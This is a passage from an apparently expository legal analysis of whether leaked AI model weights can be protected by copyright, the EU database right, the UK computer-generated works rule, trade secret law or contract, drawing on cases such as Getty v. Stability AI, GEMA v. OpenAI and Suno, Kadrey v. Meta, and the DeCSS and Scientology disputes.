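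The plan has several weaknesses. A person has to write the poem, because text from a language model would raise the same authorship problem. The copyright would cover only the poem, and someone could train the model further until it could no longer reproduce the words. Courts may also refuse to let a copyright owner use a protected element to control unprotected material. In *Assessment Technologies v. WIREdata* (2003), a company tried to use its copyright in a database program to block access to public property records stored in it. WIREdata wanted the records for real estate brokers, and the appeals court ruled in its favor. The court added that even if nobody could separate the records from the protected format, WIREdata could copy both, as long as it only wanted to extract the records and not to compete by selling copies of the program.

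The developer would also have to contradict what AI companies have argued in court. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over articles its models had reproduced, OpenAI called such copying "highly anomalous". Henderson and Lemley observe that developers work hard to prevent memorization and tend to argue in court that it is rare or impossible.

### The program that runs the model

The software that comes with a model is the easiest part to protect, because copyright covers programs and people have traditionally written this software by hand. Anlatan's complaint about its Hydra code relied on this protection.

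Protecting the code does little to protect the model, though. Henderson and Lemley explain that developers usually store weights in a format that many programs can read, and that someone who has the weights can usually write a replacement program without much trouble. Small differences between programs sometimes affect whether the model works properly, but they don't create a legal barrier. Nobody needed to replace LLaMA's program, since Meta had published it.

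A developer could make its weights work only with its own software. Others would then try to work out the format and write a compatible program, and *Google v. Oracle* (2021) would give them some legal support. The Supreme Court found it fair use for Google to copy about 11,500 lines of code from Java, a programming platform, so that programmers could use commands they already knew.

### One file, test by test

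Corvane, the hypothetical developer whose model leaked through a tester's friend, has a 13 GB file of about 7 billion weights. In this example, its engineers trained the model from scratch on filtered web pages, and the file contains no program. If Corvane sued, a court would probably go through the requirements roughly as follows.

| Test | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the work fixed? | Pass | The numbers are stored in a stable file. |
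| Did a human author it? | Probably fail | Engineers chose the data and design, and a program set the values. |
| Is it creative? | Unclear | The engineers made creative choices, but these may not count as part of the file. |
| Is it more than a method or system? | Unclear | *Apple v. Franklin* favors Corvane, and section 102(b) favors the friend. |
| Is it a protected compilation? | Probably fail | Programs did most of the filtering, and the selection is not recognizable in the weights. |
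| Does it contain a work that Corvane owns? | Fail on these facts | Other people wrote the web pages. |

Suppose an engineer at Corvane finds 10,000 weights that affect how the model tells jokes and sets each one by hand, trying different values until she likes the result. She has a reasonable claim to be the author of those values. But they make up about one weight in 700,000, and the Copyright Office's position in Allen's case suggests that her copyright would cover only them. The friend could argue that even these values are functional, since the engineer chose them for what they make the model do. Corvane would have a weaker claim to most real edits, because the usual techniques calculate the changes automatically once a person has specified the desired behavior. That puts the engineer back in the position of someone writing a prompt.

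Curated fine-tuning means further training on a small, carefully chosen set of examples. If Corvane's staff wrote 2,000 sample conversations for this purpose, they would have authored the conversations, and the set might qualify as a compilation because of how they selected and arranged it. Someone who leaked the conversations would clearly infringe. But the fine-tuning program would still set the weights, so the staff's writing would help Corvane's claim over the model only to the extent that the model reproduces it. Copyright doesn't protect style, so the claim would gain nothing if the model had only picked up the staff's tone.

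Even if a person chose every weight, copyright might not cover them. A student can work out on paper the nine numbers for a tiny network that detects whether exactly one of two switches is on. She is the author of all nine, but a court could still deny her a copyright because the numbers are simply a method for getting the right answer. Nobody could work out the weights of a model of Corvane's size by hand.

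### What follows for a takedown notice

If weights are not copyrightable, a notice that concerns only weights describes no infringement. The host would owe no copyright damages for leaving the file up, so it would not need the safe harbor. Such notices can still meet every formal requirement of section 512, so hosts would probably keep removing files in response to them until a court ruled against a developer. They might continue even after that, since a decision by one federal trial court does not bind the others.

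A counter-notice from the uploader worsens the developer's position, because the developer must then apply for registration and sue to keep a US work offline. The U.S. Copyright Office requires applicants to identify the author and disclaim any machine-made material that is more than minimal. If the developer disclaimed all the values its training program had set, it would give up its claim to nearly the whole file. If it claimed everything, as Allen did, it could expect the Office to refuse registration, as it did in his case.

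If the Office refuses to register the weights, the developer can still sue for infringement under section 411 of the Copyright Act, provided it notifies the Office, which may then join the case to argue that the work does not qualify. The judge would have to interpret the statute independently, so the Office's view would be persuasive but not binding. Such a suit is one way the question could be settled, but developers have a reason to avoid it, because a loss would undermine every later notice over weights. After a clear ruling against copyright in weights from a higher court, a developer could no longer easily claim to believe in good faith that copying its weights infringes copyright, and false notices could make it liable for damages under section 512(f).

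The subpoena that lets a claimant learn an uploader's identity would also be in doubt. The claimant must swear to use the name only to protect rights under copyright law, and without a copyright it would have no such rights. An uploader who heard about the subpoena in time could ask a judge to cancel it.

A developer could still send a valid notice about other files in the same repository, such as code or documentation its staff wrote. On GitHub, the uploader could delete those files within the one-day grace period, and the weights would stay up unless the developer could rely on a right other than US copyright.

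## Rights in weights outside the United States, and rulings on what a model file contains

A developer with no US copyright in its weights could still have a British or German one, because copyright is territorial and a court normally applies the law of the country where the copying happened. The EU's reporting procedure is also broader than section 512. Article 16 of the Digital Services Act requires hosts to accept reports of any kind of illegal content, including infringements of rights that US law doesn't recognize. But the host could respond by blocking the file only for visitors in the EU.

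Most developers would probably gain little by claiming rights outside the United States. EU copyright raises much the same problems as US copyright, and the EU's separate database right is a poor fit for weights. The UK has a more promising rule, though no court is known to have applied it to a model.

### Originality in the European Union

In the EU, copyright covers a work only if it is the "author's own intellectual creation". This test first appeared in directives on particular subjects, such as computer programs. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, extended it to works in general in *Infopaq* (2009), a case about eleven-word extracts from newspaper articles. The work must show the author's free and creative choices. In *Painer* (2011), the Court held that a portrait photographer can make such choices in the pose, lighting and framing. In *Football Dataco* (2012), it held that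 the labor and skill of compiling football fixture lists could not by themselves justify copyright protection, much as *Feist* held for telephone listings.

In Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, the Portuguese lawyer Nuno Sousa e Silva doubts that weights qualify for copyright, because they are numbers rather than text in a programming language and no programmer controls their final values. He thinks a developer might answer both objections, since compiled programs are also numerical and someone has high-level control over training. He finds the functional nature of weights harder to overcome. Under the EU Court of Justice's *BSA* decision (2010), expression dictated by technical function is not original, and a weight can only be expressed as a particular number.

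This objection, like the merger doctrine in the United States, is weaker against a whole file than against a single weight. Authorship looks like the bigger obstacle in the EU too.

### The database right, condition by condition

A 1996 EU directive gives those who have invested substantially in a database the right to stop others from extracting or reusing all or a substantial part of it. The right requires investment but no creativity, so it wouldn't matter that weights have no human author. Sousa e Silva considers it a strong candidate for protecting them.

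A database must first be a collection of independent materials, which can include numbers. In *OPAP* (2004), the Court of Justice explained that materials are independent if separating them does not affect their value. Unlike the date and teams of one football match, a weight of 0.115 means nothing on its own, because its effect depends on the rest of the network.

Sousa e Silva relies on *Verlag Esterbauer* (2015), in which the Court accepted that a topographic map can be a database. It held that extracted material can have value for an interested third party even if typical users have no use for it. He infers that weights qualify if somebody values them. But the test applies to the separate pieces, and although people certainly value the whole file, a handful of weights is of little use to anyone without the others. The publisher in *Esterbauer*, by contrast, had used data from official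 maps to make maps for cyclists.

The materials must also be systematically arranged and individually accessible. Weights seem to meet this condition, because a program finds each number by its layer and its position in that layer, and couldn't run the model otherwise. Sousa e Silva, however, sees some difficulty with the arrangement.

The investment requirement is the hardest to meet. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), the Court counted money spent on seeking out existing materials but not money spent on creating new ones. A bookmaker had used the board's lists of horses running in each race, and the Court treated drawing up those lists as creation. Training likewise creates new numbers, so by that reasoning its cost would not count.

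Sousa e Silva suggests that weights are only a new representation of information in the training data, or that training merely collects and organizes numbers that already existed. The first suggestion would help the authors suing developers over that data. The second is too broad, because it would also cover the board's list of horses, whose names existed before the board listed them.

He also cites the legal scholar Matthias Leistner, who thinks that costly structuring of raw data might count as investment in a database's presentation. But in related decisions of 2004, the Court described presentation as arranging materials and making them individually accessible. Training does nearly the opposite, because nobody can look up an individual web page in the finished weights. The training set is much more likely to qualify for the right, but someone who copies only the weights takes little of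 it.

Even if weights qualified, only people and companies based in the EU could hold the right. That excludes US companies such as Meta and Anlatan, while Stability AI, which is based in London, would have to use the UK's version. Mistral is the clearest candidate among the developers whose models leaked, but it asked the Hugging Face user for credit instead of removal.

An eligible developer would get a right that lasts 15 years, far longer than most models stay useful, and a substantial new investment can start another term. Sousa e Silva expects the right to cover derivative models that still use a substantial part of the original weights. It would also bind people who had never accepted the developer's license.

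### Computer-generated works in the United Kingdom

The UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers works that have no human author, which it calls computer-generated. Copyright in these works lasts for 50 years. Under section 9(3), the author is whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". A developer that chose the data, wrote the training program and paid for the computers has a good claim to have made those arrangements.

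The section covers only literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works. Weights might count as literary, since the Act includes computer programs in that category and defines writing broadly enough to cover code. In the best-known decision, *Nova Productions v. Mazooma* (2006), the High Court held that the programmer of a pool video game, not the player, had made the arrangements for the images on the screen. By the same reasoning, the people who set up a training run would count as the authors of the resulting weights.

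Under this rule, Stability could have argued in its dispute with Runway over Stable Diffusion 1.5 that supplying the computing power was one of the necessary arrangements. UK law defines a film's producer in almost the same words, and English courts have counted paying for a film as a reason to treat someone as its producer. In the United States, Stability would have needed a signed transfer.

Section 9(3) is hard to reconcile with the originality requirement. After leaving the EU, the UK kept the EU test, under which a work must be its author's own intellectual creation, and the Court of Appeal applied that test in *THJ v. Sheridan* (2023) to the charts that a trading program displayed. A work with no human author can hardly meet the test, so a court would have to relax it for computer-generated works or accept that section 9(3) protects almost nothing.

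The section may also be repealed. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the government proposed abolishing this protection unless there was evidence of its benefits. No repeal has come to light as of early December 2026, so the section still appears to be in force.

### Rulings on other people's works inside a model

Courts have come closest to ruling on the legal status of weights in suits brought by owners of photographs, songs and books. None of the judges in the four cases below had to decide whether the developer owned its model.

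| Case | Court and date | Do the weights contain a copy? | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadrey v. Meta | Federal court in San Francisco, June 25, 2025 | Not decided | No appeal ruling known |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI | High Court, London, November 4, 2025 | No | Before the Court of Appeal in November 2026 |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | Munich Regional Court I, November 11, 2025 | Yes, of song lyrics | Pending in August 2026 |
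| GEMA v. Suno | Munich Regional Court I, July 31, 2026 | Yes, of six compositions | Open to appeal when the court ruled |

#### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty, a photo agency, sued over the training of Stable Diffusion. By the trial it had accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. It abandoned the training claim, which also ended its claim under the database right. This left secondary infringement, which covers people who import, possess or deal in an "infringing copy" that someone made elsewhere.

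Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* explains that the judge in Getty's case against Stability AI accepted that an intangible item such as a model can be an infringing copy, but only if it contains a reproduction of the work. According to Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty’s UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025), she reasoned that training on infringing copies had altered the weights, but the model had learned only patterns and features and the weights had never stored the pictures.

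Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) quotes the judge noting that by closing arguments the dispute was about an article that "never contains or stores those copies". Getty argued that making the model with infringing copies was enough, and she disagreed. The ruling therefore does not establish that image models never store pictures.

Getty obtained permission to appeal in December 2025. Tobitt (2025) reported in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’* that the judge who granted it saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the appeal hearing in November 2026, and no later judgment is known.

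A developer whose model leaked could use part of this ruling. If UK copyright covered the model's weights, a downloaded file would contain the entire protected work, so the question on which Getty lost would not arise. A business that knowingly imported or kept the file could be liable even if the leak began abroad.

#### GEMA v. OpenAI

A week after the London ruling, the Munich court reached the opposite result about a different model. The case covered lyrics by nine authors and OpenAI's models GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and composers, had shown that simple prompts made OpenAI's models output lyrics identical or nearly identical to the originals. The court concluded that the model must therefore contain them, according to Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright*. Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law* reports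 that the court found a "reproduction in any form", even though the weights held the lyrics only as probability values.

Critics dispute both the court's evidence and its concept of a copy. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* faults the court for accepting curated screenshots as sufficient proof and drawing broad conclusions about training from them. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that the mere possibility of reconstructing a work should not count when the model holds no physical copy of it. The objection about evidence seems stronger, because a compressed music file is accepted as a copy of a song even though it contains no readable notes.

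#### GEMA v. Suno

GEMA's second case was against Suno, whose music generator turns short written prompts into songs. It concerned five compositions and the refrain of a sixth, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to Conventus Law, GEMA entered only the lyrics, a style and the title, and repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times. Suno replied that its weights held only mathematically learned patterns and could not store even 1 percent of the training data.

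The court answered that GEMA had claimed only that the model stored these six works, not that it stored everything. It reasoned that lyrics affect which syllables fall on a stressed beat but do not determine a melody, so a matching melody had to come from the model. It also held that repeating the same prompt does not steer a model toward a result. Having ruled out chance and steering, the court found one matching output per work sufficient.

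It compared the weights to a JPEG image, whose data is scattered through the file, and to an MP3, which discards detail but keeps what listeners perceive. Suno objected that a copy must be stable, in an identifiable place and retrievable. The court considered these conditions met for anyone with full access to the weights. That includes anyone who has downloaded a leaked model.

Reproducing the song took up to 176 attempts, which suggests that in some cases the model rarely produced it. Coincidence is still unlikely because the chance of generating a known melody by accident is tiny. The same evidence might fail in the United States if courts there require easy extraction, as Lemley and Cooper predict.

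The EU allows copying for text and data mining (automated analysis), but the court held that this exception does not cover works that end up stored in the weights. Its order, published in Bavaria's official legal database (Gesetze Bayern, 2026), forbids Suno to reproduce the songs in Germany by storing them as parameters, as Suno did in versions 3.5 and 4. The court applied US law to the training itself and rejected fair use, but did not decide whether the weights are also copies under US law.

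When the court ruled, Suno could still appeal the decision. The OpenAI decision was under appeal by August, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

#### Why London and Munich differ

The Munich and London rulings differ largely because of the evidence. GEMA presented model outputs that matched particular works, while Getty ended up arguing about a model that stored none, so both courts could be right about the models before them. They also applied different law. The Munich court used the EU's broad definition of reproduction, and the London judge interpreted the phrase "infringing copy" in British law.

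The Court of Justice could settle the matter in the EU, but perhaps not soon. In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about the chatbot Gemini, Advocate General Szpunar gave a non-binding opinion on November 3, 2026, advising the Court to treat the questions about training as inadmissible. There was no evidence that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) still discusses the trained model, but warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

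#### Kadrey v. Meta

Thirteen authors sued Meta for training Llama on their books. The judge ruled that Meta's copying was fair use, but only on the evidence before him. He called the use "highly transformative". He also thought the authors might have won if they had shown that large numbers of AI-written books would hurt the market for theirs. In the excerpts that Barry Sookman quotes, the judge wrote that the plaintiffs "presented no meaningful evidence on market dilution at all".

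The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* also claimed that Llama was an unlawful derivative work of their books. The court rejected that claim, but Lemley and Cooper stress that US courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of works it has memorized. *Kadrey* also did not decide whether Meta has a copyright in Llama. A use can be transformative because it gives copied material a new purpose, even if no one authored the resulting weights.

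### Two descriptions of the same weights

Developers describe weights differently depending on which side of a dispute they are on. In the March 2023 notice in GitHub's public archive, Meta's agent swore to be acting for "the owner of an exclusive right" in LLaMA. That July, a group of authors sued Meta in *Kadrey*. In its September motion to dismiss, Meta described training as a way of modeling language statistically and argued that copyright does not protect the linguistic information a model extracts from books.

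In 2022 Stability AI called the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5 a leak of its intellectual property. In 2025 it defeated Getty Images' secondary copyright infringement claim in the High Court in London, which found that Stable Diffusion's weights held learned patterns and no copies of the training images.

These positions are compatible because whether weights copy other people's expression is a separate question from whether they contain any of the developer's own. A historian who takes only facts from earlier books does not infringe their copyright, and she still owns the copyright in her own. Meta could argue that training took only unprotected information from the authors' books, and that its engineers' choices of data, design and training method made the weights original.

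That is the best available answer, but the historian chose her own sentences, while a program set Meta's weights. The more a developer insists that an algorithm merely measured patterns in the data, the weaker its claim that a human authored the weights. Someone defending an upload of leaked weights could quote the developer's own court filings in response.

US courts can sometimes stop a party from contradicting a position that won it an earlier case. But they usually require a clear inconsistency, and the historian's example suggests there isn't one here. The greater risk for a developer is that a judge finds its earlier description of weights convincing.

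Losing a training case could also weaken a developer's ownership claim. Under section 103 of the US Copyright Act, copyright in a derivative work or compilation does not extend to any part that uses protected material unlawfully. A book's influence is spread through the weights, so an uploader could argue that the lawful part can't be separated from the rest. *Kadrey* helps Meta here because the court found its training to be fair use, which is lawful, and did not treat Llama as a derivative of the books.

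In *Suno*, the court held the company responsible for infringing songs because its training and infrastructure had a decisive influence on the outputs. A developer might argue that this influence also makes it the author of the weights, although a company can be responsible for a product's contents without having created them, as a publisher is when it reprints someone else's novel.

### Notices from people whose works are in the weights

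A novelist whose book is stored in a model could have a stronger basis for a takedown notice than the model's developer, because nobody would question that she wrote the book. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that a model has memorized a work if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of the work from it, and that such a model is a copy of the work for copyright purposes. On this view, the novelist could name her novel as the copyrighted work and the weights file as the infringing material.

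Including prompts that reproduce the text would help her, since a US court might require that the novel be easy to extract. The fair use ruling in *Kadrey* would not necessarily defeat her claim, because it concerned copying books for training, not giving the public a file that contains a book.

German law currently gives such claimants more support. Suno could not rely on the EU's protection for hosts because the court considered the model and its outputs Suno's own content. A site that stores weights uploaded by users has a better claim to that protection, but may lose it if it ignores a specific and well-founded notice. GEMA could therefore try to make a host remove any model that stores its members' songs, including a leaked one.

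A developer should be wary of encouraging third parties to send takedown notices over its leaked weights. A novelist who got the leaked copy of Corvane's model removed could make the same complaint about every authorized copy and demand payment from Corvane. No known notice over leaked weights has come from a third party, though EVOX's suit against Hugging Face relies on a related theory.

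## Trade secret and contract claims after a leak

Before a leak, a developer has a much better claim to its weights as a trade secret than as a copyrighted work. Trade secret law protects information because its holder has kept it secret, regardless of who or what produced it. Written Description (2025), a law blog, contrasts this with patent law, which requires a human inventor. The biggest obstacle to copyright in weights is that a program sets the numbers, but this doesn't prevent them from being trade secrets. However, the protection lasts only as long as the weights stay secret, and a leaked model can reach thousands of computers within days.

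### Why unreleased weights qualify

In the United States, a developer can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) of 2016 or under similar state laws. The federal definition of a trade secret, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, covers technical "programs, or codes" in any form of storage. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have value because other people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily work it out by proper means.

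Weights on a company's own servers easily meet the second condition. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom On-Line Com* (1995), a dispute over Scientology's training texts, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed some circumstantial evidence of value: what the owner spent on producing the information, how carefully it guarded it, and whether others would pay for access. A developer can point to its computing bills and paying customers. It doesn't need an existing competitor, because potential competition is enough. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by Beck Reed Riden, a law firm that litigates such cases, concludes that the weights of leading models "comfortably satisfy" the definition.

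The church had trouble partly because it couldn't say exactly what its secret was. It claimed whole texts, parts of which had already appeared in the press, and the judge could not tell at what point such a secret would be lost. A developer can identify its secret precisely by giving the weight file's name, size and hash.

Even without a leak, customers can observe a hosted model's behavior through its paid interface and partly reconstruct it in a rival system, as The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* points out. This is distillation, in which someone trains one model on another's answers. Courts have not decided whether it breaches the DTSA, according to a lawyer quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. Either way, distillation imitates the model's behavior without disclosing its weights, so they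 remain secret.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, sets nearly the same conditions. Information counts as secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it "as a body" or in its precise configuration. That wording suits weights well, because a single weight is worthless and the value lies in having billions of them in the right order. The database right fits poorly because it requires independent items, and weights have value only in combination.

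### Did Meta do enough to keep LLaMA secret?

The judge in *Netcom* said that efforts to protect a trade secret need only be reasonable, not extreme. His examples included telling employees that a secret exists, limiting access to those who need it, requiring confidentiality agreements and locking documents away. The church had gone much further, with safes, alarms and electronic sensors attached to the papers, and he found this more than adequate. A developer that restricts access to its servers, logs downloads and has its staff sign confidentiality agreements would probably meet the standard.

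LLaMA is a harder case because Meta gave copies to outsiders, though that alone does not end secrecy. The closest precedent involves CSS, the scrambling system that stopped people from copying DVDs. Film and electronics companies licensed it to many manufacturers, gave each a different master key, and required all of them to keep the technology confidential. In *DVD Copy Control Association, Inc. v. Bunner*, the trial judge found that the licensing body had made reasonable efforts for nearly three years to keep CSS secret. The California Court of Appeal decided the case on other issues in 2004.

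Meta had some of the same protections as the DVD companies. It approved applicants case by case, limited them to noncommercial research, and apparently sent each one a personal download link, much as the DVD companies issued individual keys. But the link did not restrict what researchers did with the files after downloading them. Meta's license also set conditions for licensees who distributed copies, and a company that expects recipients to pass a file on will struggle to argue that it was keeping the file secret.

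A court would also ask how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them, as the two senators did in their letter to the company. Meta would have a fair argument if it gave LLaMA to a few dozen laboratories that had promised confidentiality, but it would probably lose if it approved thousands of people and only told them not to make money from the model.

### When publication ends the secret

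Courts worked out how online posting affects a trade secret in disputes over DVD scrambling and Scientology's texts. In *Netcom*, Dennis Erlich, a critic of the church, had posted its confidential course materials to an internet discussion group. He said eight of the documents had already appeared there anonymously. The judge reasoned that more than 25 million people could have read those earlier posts, and that anyone hoping to compete with the church was likely to look there. The judge therefore considered the texts "generally known" to the church's potential competitors.

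The judge thought the first posters had probably obtained the texts improperly, but this did not make them secret again. He was troubled that an anonymous poster, or one with no money to pay damages, could permanently destroy a trade secret and leave nobody to hold responsible. He still refused the church an injunction on its trade secret claim. Under copyright law, which does not require secrecy, he ordered Erlich to stop copying nearly all of the same documents.

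Arnaldo Lerma, a former Scientologist, put Church of Scientology texts online on July 31 and August 1, 1995, and a court ordered him to stop on August 11. *The Washington Post* quoted 46 words from some of the texts. In *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma* (1995), Judge Brinkema ruled for the *Post*, holding that by August 11 the texts were effectively in the public domain and "impossible to retrieve". She also relied on the fact that they had been in an open court file for 28 months.

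In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner*, the secret was the CSS technology contained in DeCSS, a program for unscrambling DVDs. DeCSS appeared online on October 6, 1999. Film industry lawyers sent 66 demands to websites and internet providers in November, and about 25 of the sites came down. When the licensing body sued on December 27, it counted about 93 web pages that still carried the program or linked to it. A trial judge ordered the defendants to stop posting it. In 2003, the Supreme Court of California held that such an order did not violate free speech if trade secret law justified it. The appeals court then found that trade secret law did not justify the order.

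The California Court of Appeal said that information posted online can remain a trade secret if the publication is "sufficiently obscure or transient or otherwise limited". But other sites had quickly republished DeCSS for an eager audience, and by the time of the lawsuit anyone who wanted it could get it. LLaMA's situation looks similar. When Meta's agent wrote to GitHub on March 20, 2023, the torrent had been running for 17 days, the press had covered it, and Presser was offering a second full copy. Any secrecy the model had was probably gone by then.

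Other leaks may disclose less. The judge in *Netcom* thought publishing fragments might not ruin a secret whose value depends on having the whole. The page with the supposed Anthropic upload had only one of a model's 772 parts, which would disclose very little even if the file were genuine. A quantized leak such as miqu contains rounded numbers, so the developer could still claim the more precise originals as a secret. Users pressed Mistral for the unrounded weights, which suggests the unrounded weights still had value.

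### Who remains liable

Publication of a trade secret doesn't excuse the person who caused it. Under the DTSA, breaking a duty of secrecy counts as improper means, as do theft, bribery and espionage. Both California rulings discuss *Underwater Storage v. United States Rubber* (1966), in which a federal appeals court accepted that the rest of the world may copy a secret once it is out, but said that "this should not protect the misappropriator or his privies" (people closely connected to the wrongdoer). An approved researcher who passed on LLaMA in breach of a duty to Meta could therefore owe damages even though anyone can now get the model, unless the deadline for Meta to sue has passed.

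People who received the file from the leaker can be liable too. Acquiring a trade secret is misappropriation if the person knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. Judge Brinkema wrote in 1995 that someone who merely downloads information from the internet commits no misconduct, but that is hard to reconcile with the DTSA, which Congress passed in 2016. If a post calls a file "leaked" and hardly anyone else has it yet, a person who downloads it has good reason to know where it came from.

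After the file has spread, it matters much less whether someone who reposts it knew where it came from. In *Bunner*, the licensing body argued that anyone who knew about the theft should be liable for reposting DeCSS. The court answered that nearly everyone knows about the theft in a well-publicized case, so the general public could be liable for passing the information on. Someone who reposts information that is already public discloses no secret. The developer therefore has to prove that the defendant posted the file before it became public, and the licensing body couldn't show when Bunner had first posted DeCSS. Repository histories would make the timing easier to prove for weights, but BitTorrent keeps no comparable public record of who downloaded a file and when.

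A developer may also publish its weights by mistake, for example by making a private repository public. Someone who finds them has done nothing improper, but the DTSA still forbids that person from using or disclosing the secret if they learn of the mistake before materially changing position, for instance by building a business on the weights. It therefore helps the developer to contact the finder quickly.

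EU law similarly applies to people who knew or ought to have known that someone else had disclosed the secret unlawfully. A court there must lift an injunction on request if the information has stopped being secret and the defendant did not cause this. Someone uninvolved in the leak can therefore benefit from the rule, though the leaker cannot.

### What the remedies can reach

| Remedy under US law | Main conditions | What it can reach |
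|---|---|---|
| Damages | Loss to the owner, gain to the defendant, or a reasonable royalty | The money of a leaker, or of a company that used the model |
| Injunction | A secret that still exists, or an unfair head start for the defendant | What the defendants do with their own copies |
| Seizure without warning | Improper means, possession of the file, and a likelihood that the defendant would hide or destroy it | A particular computer or disk |
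| Criminal prosecution | Intent to benefit someone other than the owner, and knowledge that this will injure the owner | A person or company that prosecutors can identify and bring to court |

If the defendant acted willfully and maliciously, a court can add a further award of up to twice the ordinary damages. A $10 million award could then become $30 million, though few individual leakers could pay either sum. The loss may also be hard to prove. Meta gave LLaMA to researchers for free and released a successor to the public within five months, so it would have little evidence of lost sales or of what a license was worth. The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered, or should have discovered, the misappropriation.

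An injunction can forbid a defendant from disclosing a trade secret and can also require steps to protect it, which could mean deleting copies or identifying everyone who received one. These orders are most useful in the first hours of a leak, when few people have copies.

Seizure is the fastest remedy and the hardest to obtain. The judge hears only the owner's side and must find, among other things, that the defendant would evade an ordinary order. The owner must not have publicized the request, and the court must hold a hearing within seven days. Federal officers carry out the seizure, and the owner must post security in case it is wrongful. The provision fits a leaker who keeps newly stolen weights on one laptop well. It doesn't fit a host that innocently stores a user's upload, because the host hasn't used improper means, or a torrent, because the files aren't on a single disk that officers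 could seize.

The criminal penalty for theft of a trade secret is up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains that for the ordinary offense, the thief must know that the theft will harm the owner and benefit someone else. This is easy to show if an engineer sells weights to a rival. It is less clear if someone posts them on 4chan for fun, though prosecutors could argue that every company that downloads them benefits.

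The US statute also applies to conduct abroad, but only if the offender is American or someone did something in the United States to further the offense. Uploading the file to a US host would probably qualify. The statute still gives a court little practical power over a person who never comes to the country, and none over a person nobody can identify. A developer can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the judge for a subpoena to the host, but this is slower than getting a copyright subpoena, which a court clerk issues.

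### Why there is no takedown notice for trade secrets

None of these remedies makes a host remove anything quickly. Congress has never created a takedown procedure for trade secrets like the one section 512 provides for copyright. A developer can still ask a host to remove the weights, and the host may agree. Hugging Face, for example, accepts complaints about intellectual property in general. But a host faces no statutory deadline and little risk if it declines.

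The risk is low because section 230 of the Communications Act prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Section 230 has an exception for laws "pertaining to intellectual property", which is why a host needs the separate safe harbor against copyright claims. The exception does not cover civil claims under the DTSA. According to the text published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, courts applying other federal statutes may not treat the DTSA's civil provisions as an intellectual property law.

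A clause in the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) keeps it from being treated as an intellectual property law under other federal statutes, including Section 230. Section 230's exception for intellectual property claims therefore doesn't cover a civil DTSA claim, and the host keeps its immunity for what users upload. A federal court in Massachusetts read the clause this way in 2018 when it dismissed a DTSA claim against the employer-review site Glassdoor over what its users had written.

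State trade secret claims are less predictable. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, limits Section 230's intellectual property exception to federal law, so a host there is also immune from state claims. The Third Circuit, based in Philadelphia, has applied the exception to a state intellectual property right. Section 230 does not protect against federal criminal charges, but a host that merely stores a file would rarely have the intent required for trade secret theft.

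A developer that wins against the uploader may still be unable to enforce the judgment against the host. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a divided California Supreme Court set aside an order requiring the review site Yelp, which had not been a party to the case, to delete posts that a lower court had found defamatory. A judge can order the uploader to delete a repository, which works if the uploader can be identified and obeys.

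Copyright looks much more attractive by comparison. In a second ruling in *Netcom*, which Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* summarizes, the court held that an internet provider could be liable for contributing to a user's copyright infringement. The safe harbor has since given hosts a way to avoid that liability. A developer with a strong trade secret claim and a weak copyright claim therefore has good reason to assert the copyright claim. It can send a form to a known address and usually get the weights removed quickly, whereas pursuing the trade secret claim would mean suing someone it may not be able to find.

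In the EU, by contrast, a report under the Digital Services Act can also concern an unlawfully disclosed trade secret. A host that ignores a report can lose its protection from liability, but only if a careful host could recognize the illegality without a detailed legal examination. That would be difficult for a host to do with model weights, because it can't check whether they are secret or where they came from.

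### What a contract adds

An article in *The Leaflet* calls contract drafting the "last real line of defence" for weights. Contracts protect well against known customers but poorly after a leak, because someone who joins a torrent has accepted no terms. Henderson and Lemley add that people regularly re-upload models with the license terms changed or missing, so even someone who looks for the terms may not find them. Some courts have let restrictions on a particular copy of a program bind its later owners, but courts generally disfavor such restrictions.

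The developer might still sue someone who persuaded or helped a licensee to break the contract, but it would have to show that this person knew about the contract. Such a claim could succeed against the organizer of a leak, but not against the thousands of people who downloaded the weights.

Federal copyright law may also block some contract claims. Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights equivalent to copyright, and contract law is state law. Courts usually ask whether the claim requires proof of something extra that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. Section 301 can apply even if the material isn't copyrightable. Henderson and Lemley consider that sensible, because Congress left some material free for everyone to use and a company shouldn't be able to reverse that choice in its terms of use.

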